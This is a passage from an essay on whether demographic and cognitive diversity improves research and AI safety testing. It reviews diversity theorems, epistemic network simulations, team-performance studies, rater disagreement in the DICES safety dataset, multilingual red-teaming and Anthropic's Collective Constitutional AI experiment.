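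Hong and Page imagine a large pool with many copies of each kind of solver. Suppose a thousand engineers apply for ten jobs, and a third are like Ana, a third like Ben and a third like Cara. The ten best applicants are then all like Ana. Ten applicants chosen at random have about a 97% chance of including at least one Ana and one Ben, and a group with both always reaches version 4.

The result depends mostly on several of its assumptions. Everyone must agree on which versions are better. Nobody may make a version worse, so adding people can't hurt. Someone in the pool must be able to change any version that isn't the best one. Copies of the same person must achieve no more together than one would alone, although ten real experts with the same training would at least divide up the work.

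The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised the theorem in 2014 and, according to Romaniega, showed that it was false as originally stated because Hong and Page had not ruled out ties. Suppose versions 2 and 3 tie, each blocking two-thirds of attacks. One engineer might turn 2 into 3, and another might turn 3 back into 2. Each version has somebody who can change it, as the theorem requires, but nobody knows how to get from either to version 4.

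Daniel Kuehn replied in 2017 that a simple tie-breaking rule would solve the problem, since people don't normally become paralysed when two options are equally good. Romaniega answers that choosing between versions 2 and 3 still doesn't produce version 4. This seems right, but the problem does go away if we assume that, for each version except the best, somebody can strictly improve it.

Thompson also criticized the theorem as trivial. Romaniega agrees and gives a simpler proof. If no individual can always solve the problem, and for every imperfect answer someone in a mixed group can improve it, the mixed group must do better. The difficult-looking probability theory only ensures that a large enough random sample contains the right people. In one example with twelve kinds of solver, the sample needs about 17 people on average, even if the best solver needs just one particular partner.

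Thompson also argued that Hong and Page's computer simulations showed a benefit of randomness. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), Daniel Singer replied that the random groups did well because their members used different methods. His reply supports the idea behind the theorem, but it doesn't make the theorem's assumptions more realistic.

Romaniega proved a theorem with the opposite conclusion, that ability trumps diversity, to show how much depends on those assumptions. In this theorem, people can make mistakes and disagree. Suppose Ben turns version 2 into version 3, and Cara, wrongly thinking this is worse, changes it back, so the group stops at version 2. A less varied group whose members never make such mistakes always reaches the best version, while the more varied group sometimes gets stuck. Romaniega doesn't claim that this theorem describes real groups either.

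Hong and Page suggested that an organisation could use their result to choose between the 20 highest-scoring applicants out of 1,000 and 20 chosen at random, but it can help only if the 20 highest scorers all think in exactly the same way. So the theorem gives a fellowship like MATS no reason to choose its fellows by lottery. It does suggest considering what an applicant can do that the rest of the group can't, as well as the applicant's score.

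How much variety helps also depends on the difficulty of the problem. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reviews models in which people search a landscape of possible solutions for the highest point, which is the best solution. If the landscape is one smooth hill, anybody who keeps climbing reaches the top, and variety adds little. If it has many peaks, people who start in different places or climb in different ways are less likely to all end up on the same low peak.

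### Agreeing too soon

In Hong and Page's theorem, everybody can see at once whether a solution is better. Scientists usually have to run experiments to find out, and the results can mislead them. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman examined what happens when scientists share such results. He begins with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is in fact better than the old one. They initially put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each researcher works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one.

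Both researchers testing the new treatment happen to get slightly discouraging results. Each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. When all four researchers pool these results, their probabilities that the new treatment is better fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Now nobody thinks it is better, so nobody tests it again, and work on the old treatment can't reveal the mistake. The chance of two such unlucky results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about the other's result, their probability would have been about 0.56, and they would have tested the new treatment again.

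Zollman then simulated communities of up to about ten researchers. When everyone saw everyone else's results, the community agreed quickly but was more likely to settle on the worse treatment. When the researchers formed a ring and each saw only two neighbours' results, they took longer to agree but were right more often. A misleading result reached only two other researchers, so somebody usually kept testing the better treatment long enough to show that it worked.

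Zollman later used the history of stomach ulcers as a real example. A 1954 study reported that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and for decades doctors believed that acid caused ulcers. In the 1980s, researchers showed that bacteria were usually responsible. Later historical work suggests that most researchers had already given up on bacteria before 1954, so the example may not fit the model well.

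The finding about communication holds in fewer cases than Zollman first thought. In Zollman's simulations, the better treatment had a success rate of 50.1% and the other had 50%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) repeated the simulations with other settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage was below two percentage points when the better treatment's success rate was 51%, and it vanished at 52.5%.

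Community size also mattered. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the ring found the better treatment every time, and the fully connected community did so 99.1% of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected community. Restricting communication helped only when the community was small, the data were scarce and the options were nearly equal. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd for scientists to share less data just when data are hardest to get. They suggest requiring more evidence before dropping a theory, or having some researchers keep testing an unpopular option while everyone sees all the results.

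A more robust finding is that a community needs transient diversity, meaning that its members disagree long enough to test the alternatives properly and then converge. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many seemingly different ways to improve group problem solving rely on this mechanism, because they widen the search or slow the spread of a popular answer. If the disagreement never ends, some researchers keep acting on the worse theory.

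A wish to fit in can also hide useful disagreement. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) found that when researchers care about agreeing with their neighbours, it matters who pressures whom, as well as who shares evidence with whom. Conformity helped in the paper's models only in special cases.

Even among ideal reasoners, who talks to whom affects how accurate the group's beliefs are. In *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds*, Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 100 honest, cooperative agents, each of whom started with one piece of evidence about which of two claims was true. When the agents mixed freely and could share a lot of evidence, they converged on the truth. When they mostly met agents who already agreed with them, sharing a lot of evidence split them into two confident camps, and the group's beliefs were least accurate. Agents who started with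 misleading evidence kept collecting more of it from one another.

Stein and colleagues conclude that limits on sharing can help when homophily is high. Reducing homophily would be better for a research field, since the best results in their model came from agents who mixed and shared freely. The separation between AI safety and AI ethics is therefore some cause for concern, although sharing a co-author is different from sharing a belief, and the measured co-authorship figures can't simply be put into the model.

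Two communities in contact may also fail to settle a disagreement if they share the wrong information. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) describes a simulation based on an eighteenth-century dispute over whether burning objects release a substance called phlogiston or take up oxygen. Eight agents mostly observed gas and eight observed changes in weight. When the agents shared only what each theory predicted, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the weight observers came to favour oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

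AI safety and AI ethics researchers could likewise read each other's results for years and still disagree about what causes harm. In these simulations, it helped when each group told the other how strongly its own evidence supported each explanation. That could just as easily spread a mistake if the more confident group were wrong.

### Criticism from different social positions

In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Helen Longino argues that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions. For example, chipped stones can look like evidence that men's hunting drove human evolution if archaeologists assume that men made them to kill animals, but the same stones support a different account if archaeologists assume that women made them to prepare plants. Scientists can't easily question an assumption that all their colleagues share, so Longino argues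 that objectivity depends more on criticism within the scientific community than on any individual's open mind.

Longino sets four conditions for such a community. It must have recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences. Its members must change their views in response to good criticism. They must share some public standards, so that critics and defenders can argue about the same thing. And they must take people as seriously as their arguments deserve, whatever their social or political power.

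Safety tests depend on background assumptions too. A team that tests a chatbot only in English may assume, without noticing, that the chatbot's safeguards work similarly in Hausa. If the team ignores a Hausa speaker who has seen them fail, the field comes no closer to meeting any of Longino's conditions.

Standpoint theorists, including Sandra Harding, Nancy Hartsock and Patricia Hill Collins, argue that people in subordinate positions can have an advantage in understanding some subjects. Collins describes Black women who worked as servants in white American households and learned how those families lived, while their employers knew little about the servants' lives. Most standpoint theorists think people have to work out this kind of insight, usually with others in the same position, and don't get it automatically by belonging to a group.

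People who label AI training data for low pay may know how often they have to guess to meet a deadline, and the engineers who use the labels may never learn this. It is harder to say which social position would help somebody interpret a model's internal computations. The standpoint argument is therefore strongest for questions about how people make and use AI systems and whom the systems harm. Longino's argument applies more widely, because it requires only that critics hold different assumptions, not that any group has a general advantage.

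A simulation by the philosopher Jingyi Wu gives a rather bleak version of the standpoint idea. In Wu's model, a dominant group ignores a marginalised group's results, while the marginalised group learns from everyone. The marginalised researchers then reach the truth more often than they would if everyone listened to each other, because they see all the evidence and the dominant group, which sees less of it, spends longer testing a range of options. But the dominant group can go on believing the worse theory because it never uses the marginalised group's findings.

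### Demographic diversity as a proxy

In nearly all these models, people differ in their methods, evidence or opinions. In a 2025 review, Zollman sets demographic diversity aside, noting that its relationship with diversity of opinion is complicated. Critics object that demographic diversity is therefore a poor proxy for the kind of diversity that reduces errors, and that an organisation that wants different ideas should look for them directly.

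Suppose 10% of applicants from the group that dominates a field doubt some mistaken assumption, and 20% of applicants from an under-represented group do. Ten people hired from the dominant group would have a 65% chance of including at least one doubter, compared with 89% for ten from the under-represented group. Group membership would therefore be a useful proxy for doubt, but an employer who asked applicants about the assumption could find a doubter in either group. If the employer instead screened for people who accept the assumption, as a score for agreement about AI risk might do, it would have no doubters, however varied its staff.

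The best reply to this objection is that employers can ask only about assumptions they have noticed, and the most dangerous errors may come from assumptions nobody has thought to question. People who have lived in different countries, spoken different languages or been treated differently by institutions are more likely to disagree about some assumption, even if no employer can predict which one. This is a reasonable argument, but it applies equally to variety in training and work experience, which are probably better guides to how somebody thinks about many technical questions.

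Demographic diversity could also help without bringing in new ideas. Sina Fazelpour and Daniel Steel modelled people who tend to conform to members of their own social group. In a mixed team, each person has fewer people to conform to and so relies more on the evidence. The presence of newcomers therefore makes it easier for existing members to disagree. In the model, mixed teams learned better than uniform ones as long as the tendency to conform was mild. Experiments are needed to test whether real teams behave this way.

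### What a research field would need

The people in a research field must first agree well enough on what counts as a better answer. In some AI safety problems this is realistic, since two teams can usually agree that a safeguard that blocks 75% of attacks is better than one that blocks 50%, if both answer harmless questions equally well. Agreement is less likely if the safeguard that blocks more attacks also refuses more harmless medical questions, because people disagree about how much inconvenience a little extra safety is worth. Researchers with different values may then keep undoing one another's work, as in Romaniega's theorem, even if each is competent. They need a procedure for settling disagreements about values, because more research skill will not settle them.

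Newcomers must also be competent enough, and their errors different enough from the group's, to improve its answer. A field could estimate both by asking its researchers for private forecasts before they discuss a question, then comparing the errors once the answer is known. If newcomers from another discipline make the same errors as everyone else, recruiting more of them won't improve the forecasts. This method works for predictions about next year's models but can't test beliefs about a catastrophe that has never happened, so nobody can measure how correlated the errors are on some of the field's most important questions.

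Some AI safety questions resemble the hard cases in Zollman's models. Researchers have only scarce, indirect evidence about whether a method would stop a much more capable future system from deceiving people, and only a few teams may be studying it. An early run of poor results could lead all of them to drop a good method. Other questions are easier. If researchers can run a million automated attacks on a safeguard overnight, they should share the results and act on them.

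Some researchers have to keep working on unpopular approaches to the hard questions. Zollman notes that exploration is a public good, because the researcher takes on the risk of trying an idea that will probably fail, while everyone benefits if it succeeds. Individuals therefore tend to explore too little. A donor could pay one team to continue with a neglected method for three years and publish everything it finds. This would preserve some disagreement without keeping results from anyone, though it would use money and people that might be needed elsewhere if the field is trying to move quickly.

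The other researchers then have to check such work and respond to it. A small pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* looked for signs of this in ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their own limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or external red-teaming of its main claim. One person judged all ten papers, and the true share with outside checks could be as high as 28%. Still, many alignment researchers seem better at admitting possible errors than at getting others to look for them.

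Finally, shared tools can make a mixed group's errors alike again. A team might include people from ten countries and five disciplines who all ask the same AI model to suggest hypotheses, write code and review the results. If the model tends to miss something, they may all miss it too. Hallgren and colleagues recommend that AI systems for science keep considering several theories and report how strongly they favour each. Teams could also use models from different developers, which would help to the extent that those models make different mistakes.

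## What experiments with mixed teams and mixed testers found

In the models, a mixed group makes fewer errors if its members' errors differ enough, but only experiments can show whether real people's errors do. One of the experiments closest to AI development took place in 2019, mainly at Columbia University. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to write programs for the same task, then compared the programs' mistakes.

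### An experiment with 400 engineers

Each program predicted people's scores on a maths test from the sort of details that appear on a job application. The programs all made predictions for the same 20,000 people, for a total of 8.2 million predictions. Cowgill and colleagues already had these people's real scores from an international survey of adult skills, so they could measure every error exactly.

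About 80% of the engineers were students on a machine-learning course, and the program was their graded homework. The others were freelancers in the United States with nearly four years of work experience on average. The team recruited 60 freelancers, though Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) had hoped for 200 in their plan for the experiment, also called *Biased Programmers?*. The results are therefore mostly about students.

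The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four groups. Three groups got training data with a selection bias against women. For example, if a sample leaves out many of the women who are good at maths, a program trained on it will underestimate women's scores.

| Training data | Advice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | None | This was the comparison group |
| Representative | None | Programs were less biased, and engineers worked longer on them |
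| Biased | A reminder that the data might be biased | Programs were more accurate, but not much less biased |
| Biased | The reminder and a plain guide to correcting the data | Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and the programs were worse than with the reminder alone |

Cowgill and colleagues also gave the programs pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender, so any difference between the two predictions had to come from gender. They concluded that biased data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour, because those with better data put in more effort and responded more to rewards for accuracy.

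The researchers found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased programs than other engineers. Engineers who did well on a psychological test of unconscious bias about gender and careers also did no better. This result is more informative about women than about some other groups. Women were 29% of the engineers, or well over 100 people, but only about 5%, or roughly 20 people across four groups, were Black or Latino. That is too few to reveal anything but a very large difference.

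But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, especially if they were the same gender. Two men were more likely than a man and a woman to be wrong about the same applicants in the same direction, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave a more accurate result than averaging two men's.

These two findings are easy to confuse. VentureBeat, a technology news site, corrected the headline and text of its report on the experiment, which had presented white men as the worst at reducing AI bias. The corrected version explains that individuals were about equally biased, but men were more likely to repeat one another's mistakes.

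### Why mixing helped when nobody was fairer

Mixing helped because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. A mixed pair could benefit as long as the woman's program made errors on different applicants from the man's, or in the other direction, even if it was no fairer or more accurate than his.

Averaging can't remove a bias that both programs share. Suppose a man and a woman both used data that underestimates women, and their programs predict 230 and 232 for a woman whose true maths score is 250. The average is still 19 points too low. The experiment supports mixed teams as a way to make predictions more accurate, but it gives little reason to expect that hiring women would remove a bias against women. Better data worked much better for that purpose.

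The four-page summary of the experiment doesn't include the size of the accuracy gain from averaging predictions across genders. The size matters because a reminder about biased data also improved accuracy and costs almost nothing. A small gain from mixing might still be worth having, but a manager would want to try the reminder first.

The experiment also doesn't show that gender itself made the errors differ. Cowgill and colleagues could assign data and advice at random, but not gender. Perhaps more of the men had taken the same courses and used the same techniques. If so, pairing engineers who use different techniques might work just as well, whatever their gender. The finding covers only pairs of men and mixed pairs, so we don't know whether two women would have done as well as a man and a woman.

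### Teams that have to work together

Cowgill and colleagues formed the teams by combining engineers' finished predictions, so teammates never worked together and could not interrupt each other or talk each other out of good ideas. Members of real teams can do both, and their results are much less impressive.

*The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. On average, demographic diversity, job-related diversity (such as differences in training) and cognitive diversity each correlated positively with team performance, but all three correlations were below 0.1.

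A correlation of 0.1 means that differences in diversity account for 1% of the variation in performance. If both follow a bell curve, the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams will perform better about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is an upper limit for these averages. An older review, *The Role of Context in Work Team Diversity Research* (Joshi and Roh, 2009), covered 8,757 teams and also found very small direct effects.

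A small average could mean that diversity hardly matters, or that it helps some teams and harms others. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues considered the second possibility in examining research on 38,304 teams. They expected demographic diversity to help teams by leading members to discuss more information, but also to hurt them by leading members to divide one another into "us" and "them". Their results linked demographic diversity to more of this division. In a safety team, a newcomer from another discipline might spot a flawed test, but colleagues might dismiss the point because of who raised it.

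The type of work also seems to matter. According to *Team diversity and performance*, The People Space's summary of research by Wallrich and colleagues for people who work in human resources, teams with routine tasks may gain nothing from diversity or even do worse. Demographic diversity was also less consistently related to performance than job-related or cognitive diversity. AI safety research includes routine work, such as applying a fixed rule to thousands of chatbot answers, which requires care and consistency. It also includes creative work, such as figuring out how a model might hide its abilities, where team members need ideas that the others haven't had.

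Some of the disappointing results could come from how researchers measure performance. Gugushvili, Fernandez and colleagues, writing for the site ScienceForWork, give the example of a manager who prefers familiar ideas and so rates a uniform team above an equally good mixed one. A manager who badly wants a diversity programme to succeed could instead overrate the mixed team. Cowgill and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing predictions with real test scores, but few teams do work that can be scored so exactly.

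Correlations between diversity and performance are also weak evidence that diversity improves performance, because the cause may run the other way, with successful organisations attracting a wider range of applicants. So the average figures don't support a promise that a more varied safety team will do noticeably better work, or a fear that it will do worse.

### Women and men in medical research

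The results for scientific papers look more favourable. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas*, examined 6.6 million medical papers published since 2000. Papers by teams of men and women were more novel and received more citations than papers by all-male or all-female teams, and the advantage was larger for more balanced teams. The advantage appeared in small and large teams and across the 45 medical subfields studied.

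Better researchers might be more likely to join mixed teams, so Yang and colleagues used fixed effects for individual researchers, which amounts to comparing papers by the same person. If Dr Silva's papers with mixed teams do better than her papers with all-female teams, her general ability can't be the reason.

The project itself could still explain the link between mixed teams and novel, influential research. A researcher with an unusually good idea may find it easier to attract collaborators from other departments, which makes the team more mixed. A large clinical trial may need many kinds of specialist and also get many citations. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by accounting for the structure of teams and their position in research networks, but no set of controls can measure how promising an idea looked before the work began. They rightly call gender balance a "correlate" of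 novel and influential research.

There may also be an explanation specific to medicine. The patent and university studies suggest that researchers who work with women are more likely to examine differences between the sexes. In a subfield that had mostly ignored those differences, such an analysis would be new, and other researchers would have a reason to cite it. A mixed team that studies a model's internal computations has no equivalent neglected topic to examine.

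Novelty and citations are also poor measures of error, because an original and widely cited paper can still be wrong. The results are therefore more relevant to whether mixed teams produce new ideas than to whether they catch mistakes. New ideas are still useful to AI safety, a young field that needs both.

### Who calls a chatbot's answer unsafe

Testers can disagree about safety without anyone making a mistake. Developers often train or test a chatbot using people's judgements of whether its answers are acceptable. Most such projects collect only three to five judgements of each item. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more to see who disagreed with whom.

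Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 groups defined by age and ethnicity. Everyone read the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer. For each conversation, participants answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a "yes" to any of these counted as judging the conversation unsafe. The researchers removed 19 people for careless work, such as answering suspiciously fast. The remaining 104 judged conversations safe about 60% of the time and unsafe 33% of the time, and were otherwise unsure.

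An expert in trust and safety also judged each conversation, and a panel of five other experts checked the judgement. The experts disagreed with the majority of the 104 raters on 34% of the conversations. Only the experts thought there was a problem in 30% of all the conversations (about 105), and only the majority of raters thought so in 4% (about 14).

These figures count against replacing experts with a diverse crowd, because a developer who did so would have approved 105 conversations that the experts rejected. Adding the crowd to the experts would have raised concerns about 14 more. But there was no correct answer to check these judgements against, as there was for the maths scores. The experts helped to write the company's guidelines, so they may have rejected some of the 105 for breaking a rule, such as the one against promoting brands, when an ordinary reader would have seen no danger.

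*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) similarly compares how experts and a diverse group of raters judged the safety of AI-generated images. The two groups often disagreed about images that reflected bias. They disagreed less overall about sexual and violent images, although the other raters accepted some violent images that the experts considered unsafe. According to the study, experts alone would probably miss some problems.

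A majority vote can miss a problem even when some of the raters recognise it. Of the 104 raters, 23 were Black. Suppose all 23 considered a conversation unsafe because of a racial insult that nobody else recognised. Only 22% of the raters would have objected, so the conversation would count as safe. A panel of five chosen at random from the 104 would include at least one Black rater about 72% of the time, but it would vote to reject the conversation only 7% of the time. To catch such problems, a developer could review a conversation again whenever one rater objects. That would also produce more false alarms, since some objections are careless or idiosyncratic.

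### How much a rater's identity explains

Differences between groups are often small and depend on what people are judging. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave AI-generated images higher scores for harm than men did. Raters generally thought an image would harm other people more than themselves, and this gap was wider for men than for women, and wider for white raters than for others. So people do try to allow for harm to others, though they may not estimate it correctly.

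Results for a broad group can also hide differences between the narrower groups within it. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) measured how much raters agreed with members of their own group compared with everyone else. A score of 1 means that belonging to the group makes no difference. Raters from Generation Z, the youngest adults, scored only 1.03, so they agreed with each other almost no more than with everyone else. But Black members of that generation scored 1.38 and white members 1.19. A company that treated one panel of young people as "the youth view" would have been averaging several different views.

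*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analysed the 350 DICES conversations and 990 companion conversations, and likewise found that raters' ethnicity, gender and age affected their safety ratings in combination, as did the severity of the content. Education had an effect for Indigenous raters that it did not have for other groups.

*PluriHarms* (2026) found that raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in how harmful they thought various prompts were. Allowing the effect of one trait to depend on another, so that being young could matter differently for women and men, raised this to 6.9%. Most of the variation came from differences between the prompts. Nearly everyone rates some requests as worse than others, which leaves less variation for raters' traits to explain.

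Identity can matter even when the percentage is low, because opposite differences can partly cancel. *Who and What?* (2026) describes earlier research in which more conservative raters rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other raters did, but text in African American English as more toxic. Across a mixture of both, those raters might look almost average, but a filter trained on their judgements could be too lenient towards racist statements and too strict with Black people's ordinary writing.

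The figures in *PluriHarms* suggest that two people with the same traits will often disagree, so a developer who hires one Black woman can't assume that her judgements represent those of other Black women. Groups large enough to show a pattern are more informative, which is why the DICES data include 104 judgements of each conversation.

To explore why groups disagree, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) used the DICES data to build a separate model of each group's majority judgements, and looked for rules that appeared in one group's model but not in the model of the overall majority. It then checked whether those rules matched conversations that one group had called unsafe and another safe. The researchers do not claim that identity causes the differences, and they warn that a person who belongs to several groups may fit none of the rules.

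Such rules could still be useful. If one group rejects a conversation because it contains an insult that others don't know, the developer can add the insult to the guidelines, and any careful rater can then look for it. The developer needed that group to discover the problem, but not to check for it every time. But if people disagree about values, such as whether a joke is acceptable, adding a line to the guidelines won't settle who is right.

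### Language, local knowledge and identity

Most calls for more diverse testers combine several things a tester might contribute. A Hausa-speaking woman who lives in Kano in northern Nigeria can read a chatbot's answers in Hausa, knows which local clinics exist, and may notice advice that would be dangerous for a woman to follow. A developer can get some of these contributions without the others.

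The 350 DICES conversations come close to isolating the effect of raters' identity. All the raters lived in the United States and all the conversations were in English, so the disagreements can't have come from testing in different languages or countries. For the 990 companion conversations, Aroyo and colleagues used raters in both India and the United States, so the two countries can be compared.

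Singapore's AI safety institute led a more direct test of the effect of language, working with other members of an international network, including Japan, Kenya and South Korea. They translated more than 6,000 prompts to test two AI models in ten languages, among them Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay. How well the safeguards worked varied with the language and the type of harm. Because the prompts had the same meaning in every language, finding these differences did not require local knowledge, but speakers of the languages had to check the translations and judge some of the answers.

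Translated prompts can't reveal a problem that nobody thought to write a prompt about. In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the non-profit Humane Intelligence instead organised a red-teaming challenge, in which people deliberately look for inputs that make a system fail. Participants from nine Asian countries tested four language models for cultural bias, in English and in their own languages, and could use what they knew about stereotypes at home. This is a better way to discover unfamiliar failures. But the participants differed from the usual testers in language, country and culture all at once, so it is unclear which of these explains their successes.

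The testers in these two exercises could report a failure but could not make a developer fix it, which puts their role closer to consultation than to control on Arnstein's ladder. Fixes are also hard to complete when anyone can download a model, as with the two that the institutes tested. The developer can release a better version, but copies that people have already downloaded will keep the fault.

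A developer could test how much fluency, local knowledge and gender each help testers find failures by giving the same chatbot to four groups for the same number of hours: English speakers with translation software, Hausa speakers who grew up in London, men who live in Kano, and women who live in Kano. If the English speakers found nearly all the failures, better translation would be the cheapest remedy. If the Londoners found many more, the developer would need fluent speakers but not necessarily local ones. Failures that only the Kano residents found would be evidence that local knowledge helps, and a difference between the men and women there would suggest that gender matters too.

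The company would need to recruit differently depending on the result. It can hire a fluent speaker almost anywhere, but it usually needs local residents for up-to-date knowledge of a place. None of the four results would show that the company needed more Hausa speakers among its permanent researchers, unless the people who received the testers' reports couldn't understand them.

### AI models as simulated raters

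Recruiting all these people is slow and expensive. An AI model can produce a judgement in seconds, and a developer can tell it to answer as a young Black woman or an elderly white man. Simulated raters would be useful if their answers matched those of real people.

*Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (2025) shows how much the answers can depend on the model. The researchers gave four models the same 1,530 urban images and asked whether each place looked unsafe. They assigned the models 36 personas that combined ethnicity, gender and age. The table gives the percentage of images that each model called unsafe with four of the personas, all Asian or Pacific Islander.

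| Persona | LLaVA 1.6 | Gemini 2.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young man | 2.4 | 25.9 | 24.5 | 25.4 |
| Young woman | 2.4 | 28.5 | 28.4 | 36.0 |
| Middle-aged man | 1.6 | 22.7 | 22.2 | 24.4 |
| Middle-aged woman | 1.7 | 27.9 | 25.2 | 29.5 |

The gap between the young woman and the young man is zero in one model, about three or four points in two others, and more than ten in GPT-5.1. Real young women and men in this group may differ by any of these amounts, and the simulation can't show which is right. The researchers say the figures describe the models, not how demographic groups see cities. The judgements were also about streets, not chatbots. Newer models may be better at this, but they would still need to be checked against real people before anyone could rely on them.

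Researchers could run such a check with the DICES data by asking a model to judge the 350 conversations as a member of each group, then comparing its answers with those of the real raters. The useful score would be the one for conversations on which groups disagree. If a group's majority agreed with everyone else's on 95% of conversations, a model that ignored its persona and always gave the general view would score 95% overall, but would be wrong every time the group disagreed.

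*PluriHarms* found that information about raters' traits substantially improved the fit of its models, so a simulated rater given more than a person's age and gender might predict that person's judgements better. But demographic and psychological traits together explained little of the variation, which is a reason to be wary of simple personas.

Even accurate personas would share one model's gaps, so all 36 would miss an insult in Hausa that the model can't recognize. In the joint exercise by national institutes, an AI judge's reliability compared with human reviewers varied by language. Developers may be most tempted to use simulated raters for languages in which human raters are hard to find, and models often had the least training data in those languages.

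Simulated raters are a reasonable way to narrow a million answers down to a few thousand for people to read. Those people should also read a random sample of the answers the model rated harmless, because otherwise nobody would find the harmful ones it missed.

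## What changes when the public is asked how AI should behave

Human raters usually judge a chatbot's answers by rules that a company has already written. Some developers have also asked members of the public what the rules should be. Each such exercise requires someone to choose the participants, write the questions, and decide whether people will discuss them or only vote. Someone must then combine the answers, use them to train a model or rewrite its rules, and test the result. In most exercises, the public takes part in one or two of these steps, and the organisers control the rest.

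### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, used public input to train a model, which they believe no one had done before. Huang and Siddarth worked at the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that tries to give the public more say over technology, and their co-authors worked at Anthropic. Anthropic's models learn partly from a constitution, which at the time was a list of principles. During training, a model uses the principles to pick the better of two answers, and the finished model learns what to prefer from those choices. The researchers kept this method but replaced Anthropic's principles with a list from the public.

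A survey firm recruited 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region but not by race, which the firm's tools didn't cover. The researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the invitation was to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

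Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant, which left 275. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because no change to a constitution could give the model a way to report anything. That is a sensible reason, but it left participants who wanted a reporting system with no way to ask for one.

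To choose among the 275 statements, Huang and colleagues looked for ones that appealed to people who otherwise disagreed. They used Polis's standard method to sort participants into two groups by how they had voted. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. Suppose the first group has 900 people and the second has 100. If 98% of the large group and 60% of the small one agree with a statement, then 94% of all participants agree, but the score is only 0.98 × 0.60, or 0.59. A statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would be included, even though fewer participants agree with it overall.

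The researchers set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. Their scoring rule protects only the groups that the voting patterns reveal. If Black participants were spread across both groups, a statement that most of them rejected could still have scored well.

### What the public's constitution changed

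About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality, answers that are easy to understand, and people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's more often described behaviour to avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models performed almost equally well on tests of capability. The public's model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6% on school maths, and Anthropic's scored 72.4% and 85.2%. A bias test measured whether the models fell back on stereotypes when a question couldn't be answered from the information given, such as which of two people, one young and one old, forgot a password. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories, including age, race, religion and disability.

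People who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful. They rated one model slightly more harmful than the other, but the paper calls the scale "harmlessness" in its text and "harmfulness" in its table, so it is unclear which one.

This is good evidence that a company can train a capable model on rules from the public, but weaker evidence that the rules were better *because* the public wrote them. The public's constitution called for answers "as unbiased and objective as possible", which is close to what the bias test measures, and a small team at Anthropic could have written the same sentence. The constitutions also differed in tone and in how repetitive they were. A fairer comparison would include several constitutions written by small teams, to see whether the public's still performed better.

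The public's model gave answers to political survey questions that were two or three percentage points less representative of Americans' opinions, for every political group from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this happened because it more often declined to take a side. If so, participants may have got the impartial assistant they asked for, which is different from one that shares their opinions. The public's model was more likely than the other model to answer factual questions, such as whether the moon landing was faked.

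The experiment had little effect on the models Anthropic sold. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, report that the company adopted only one of the principles the public had voted for. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of simple principles with a long document that explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. According to Enterprise AI World, the company sought comments on the document from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude. Votes on one-line statements would be hard to incorporate into such a document.

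### How the counting rule changes the result

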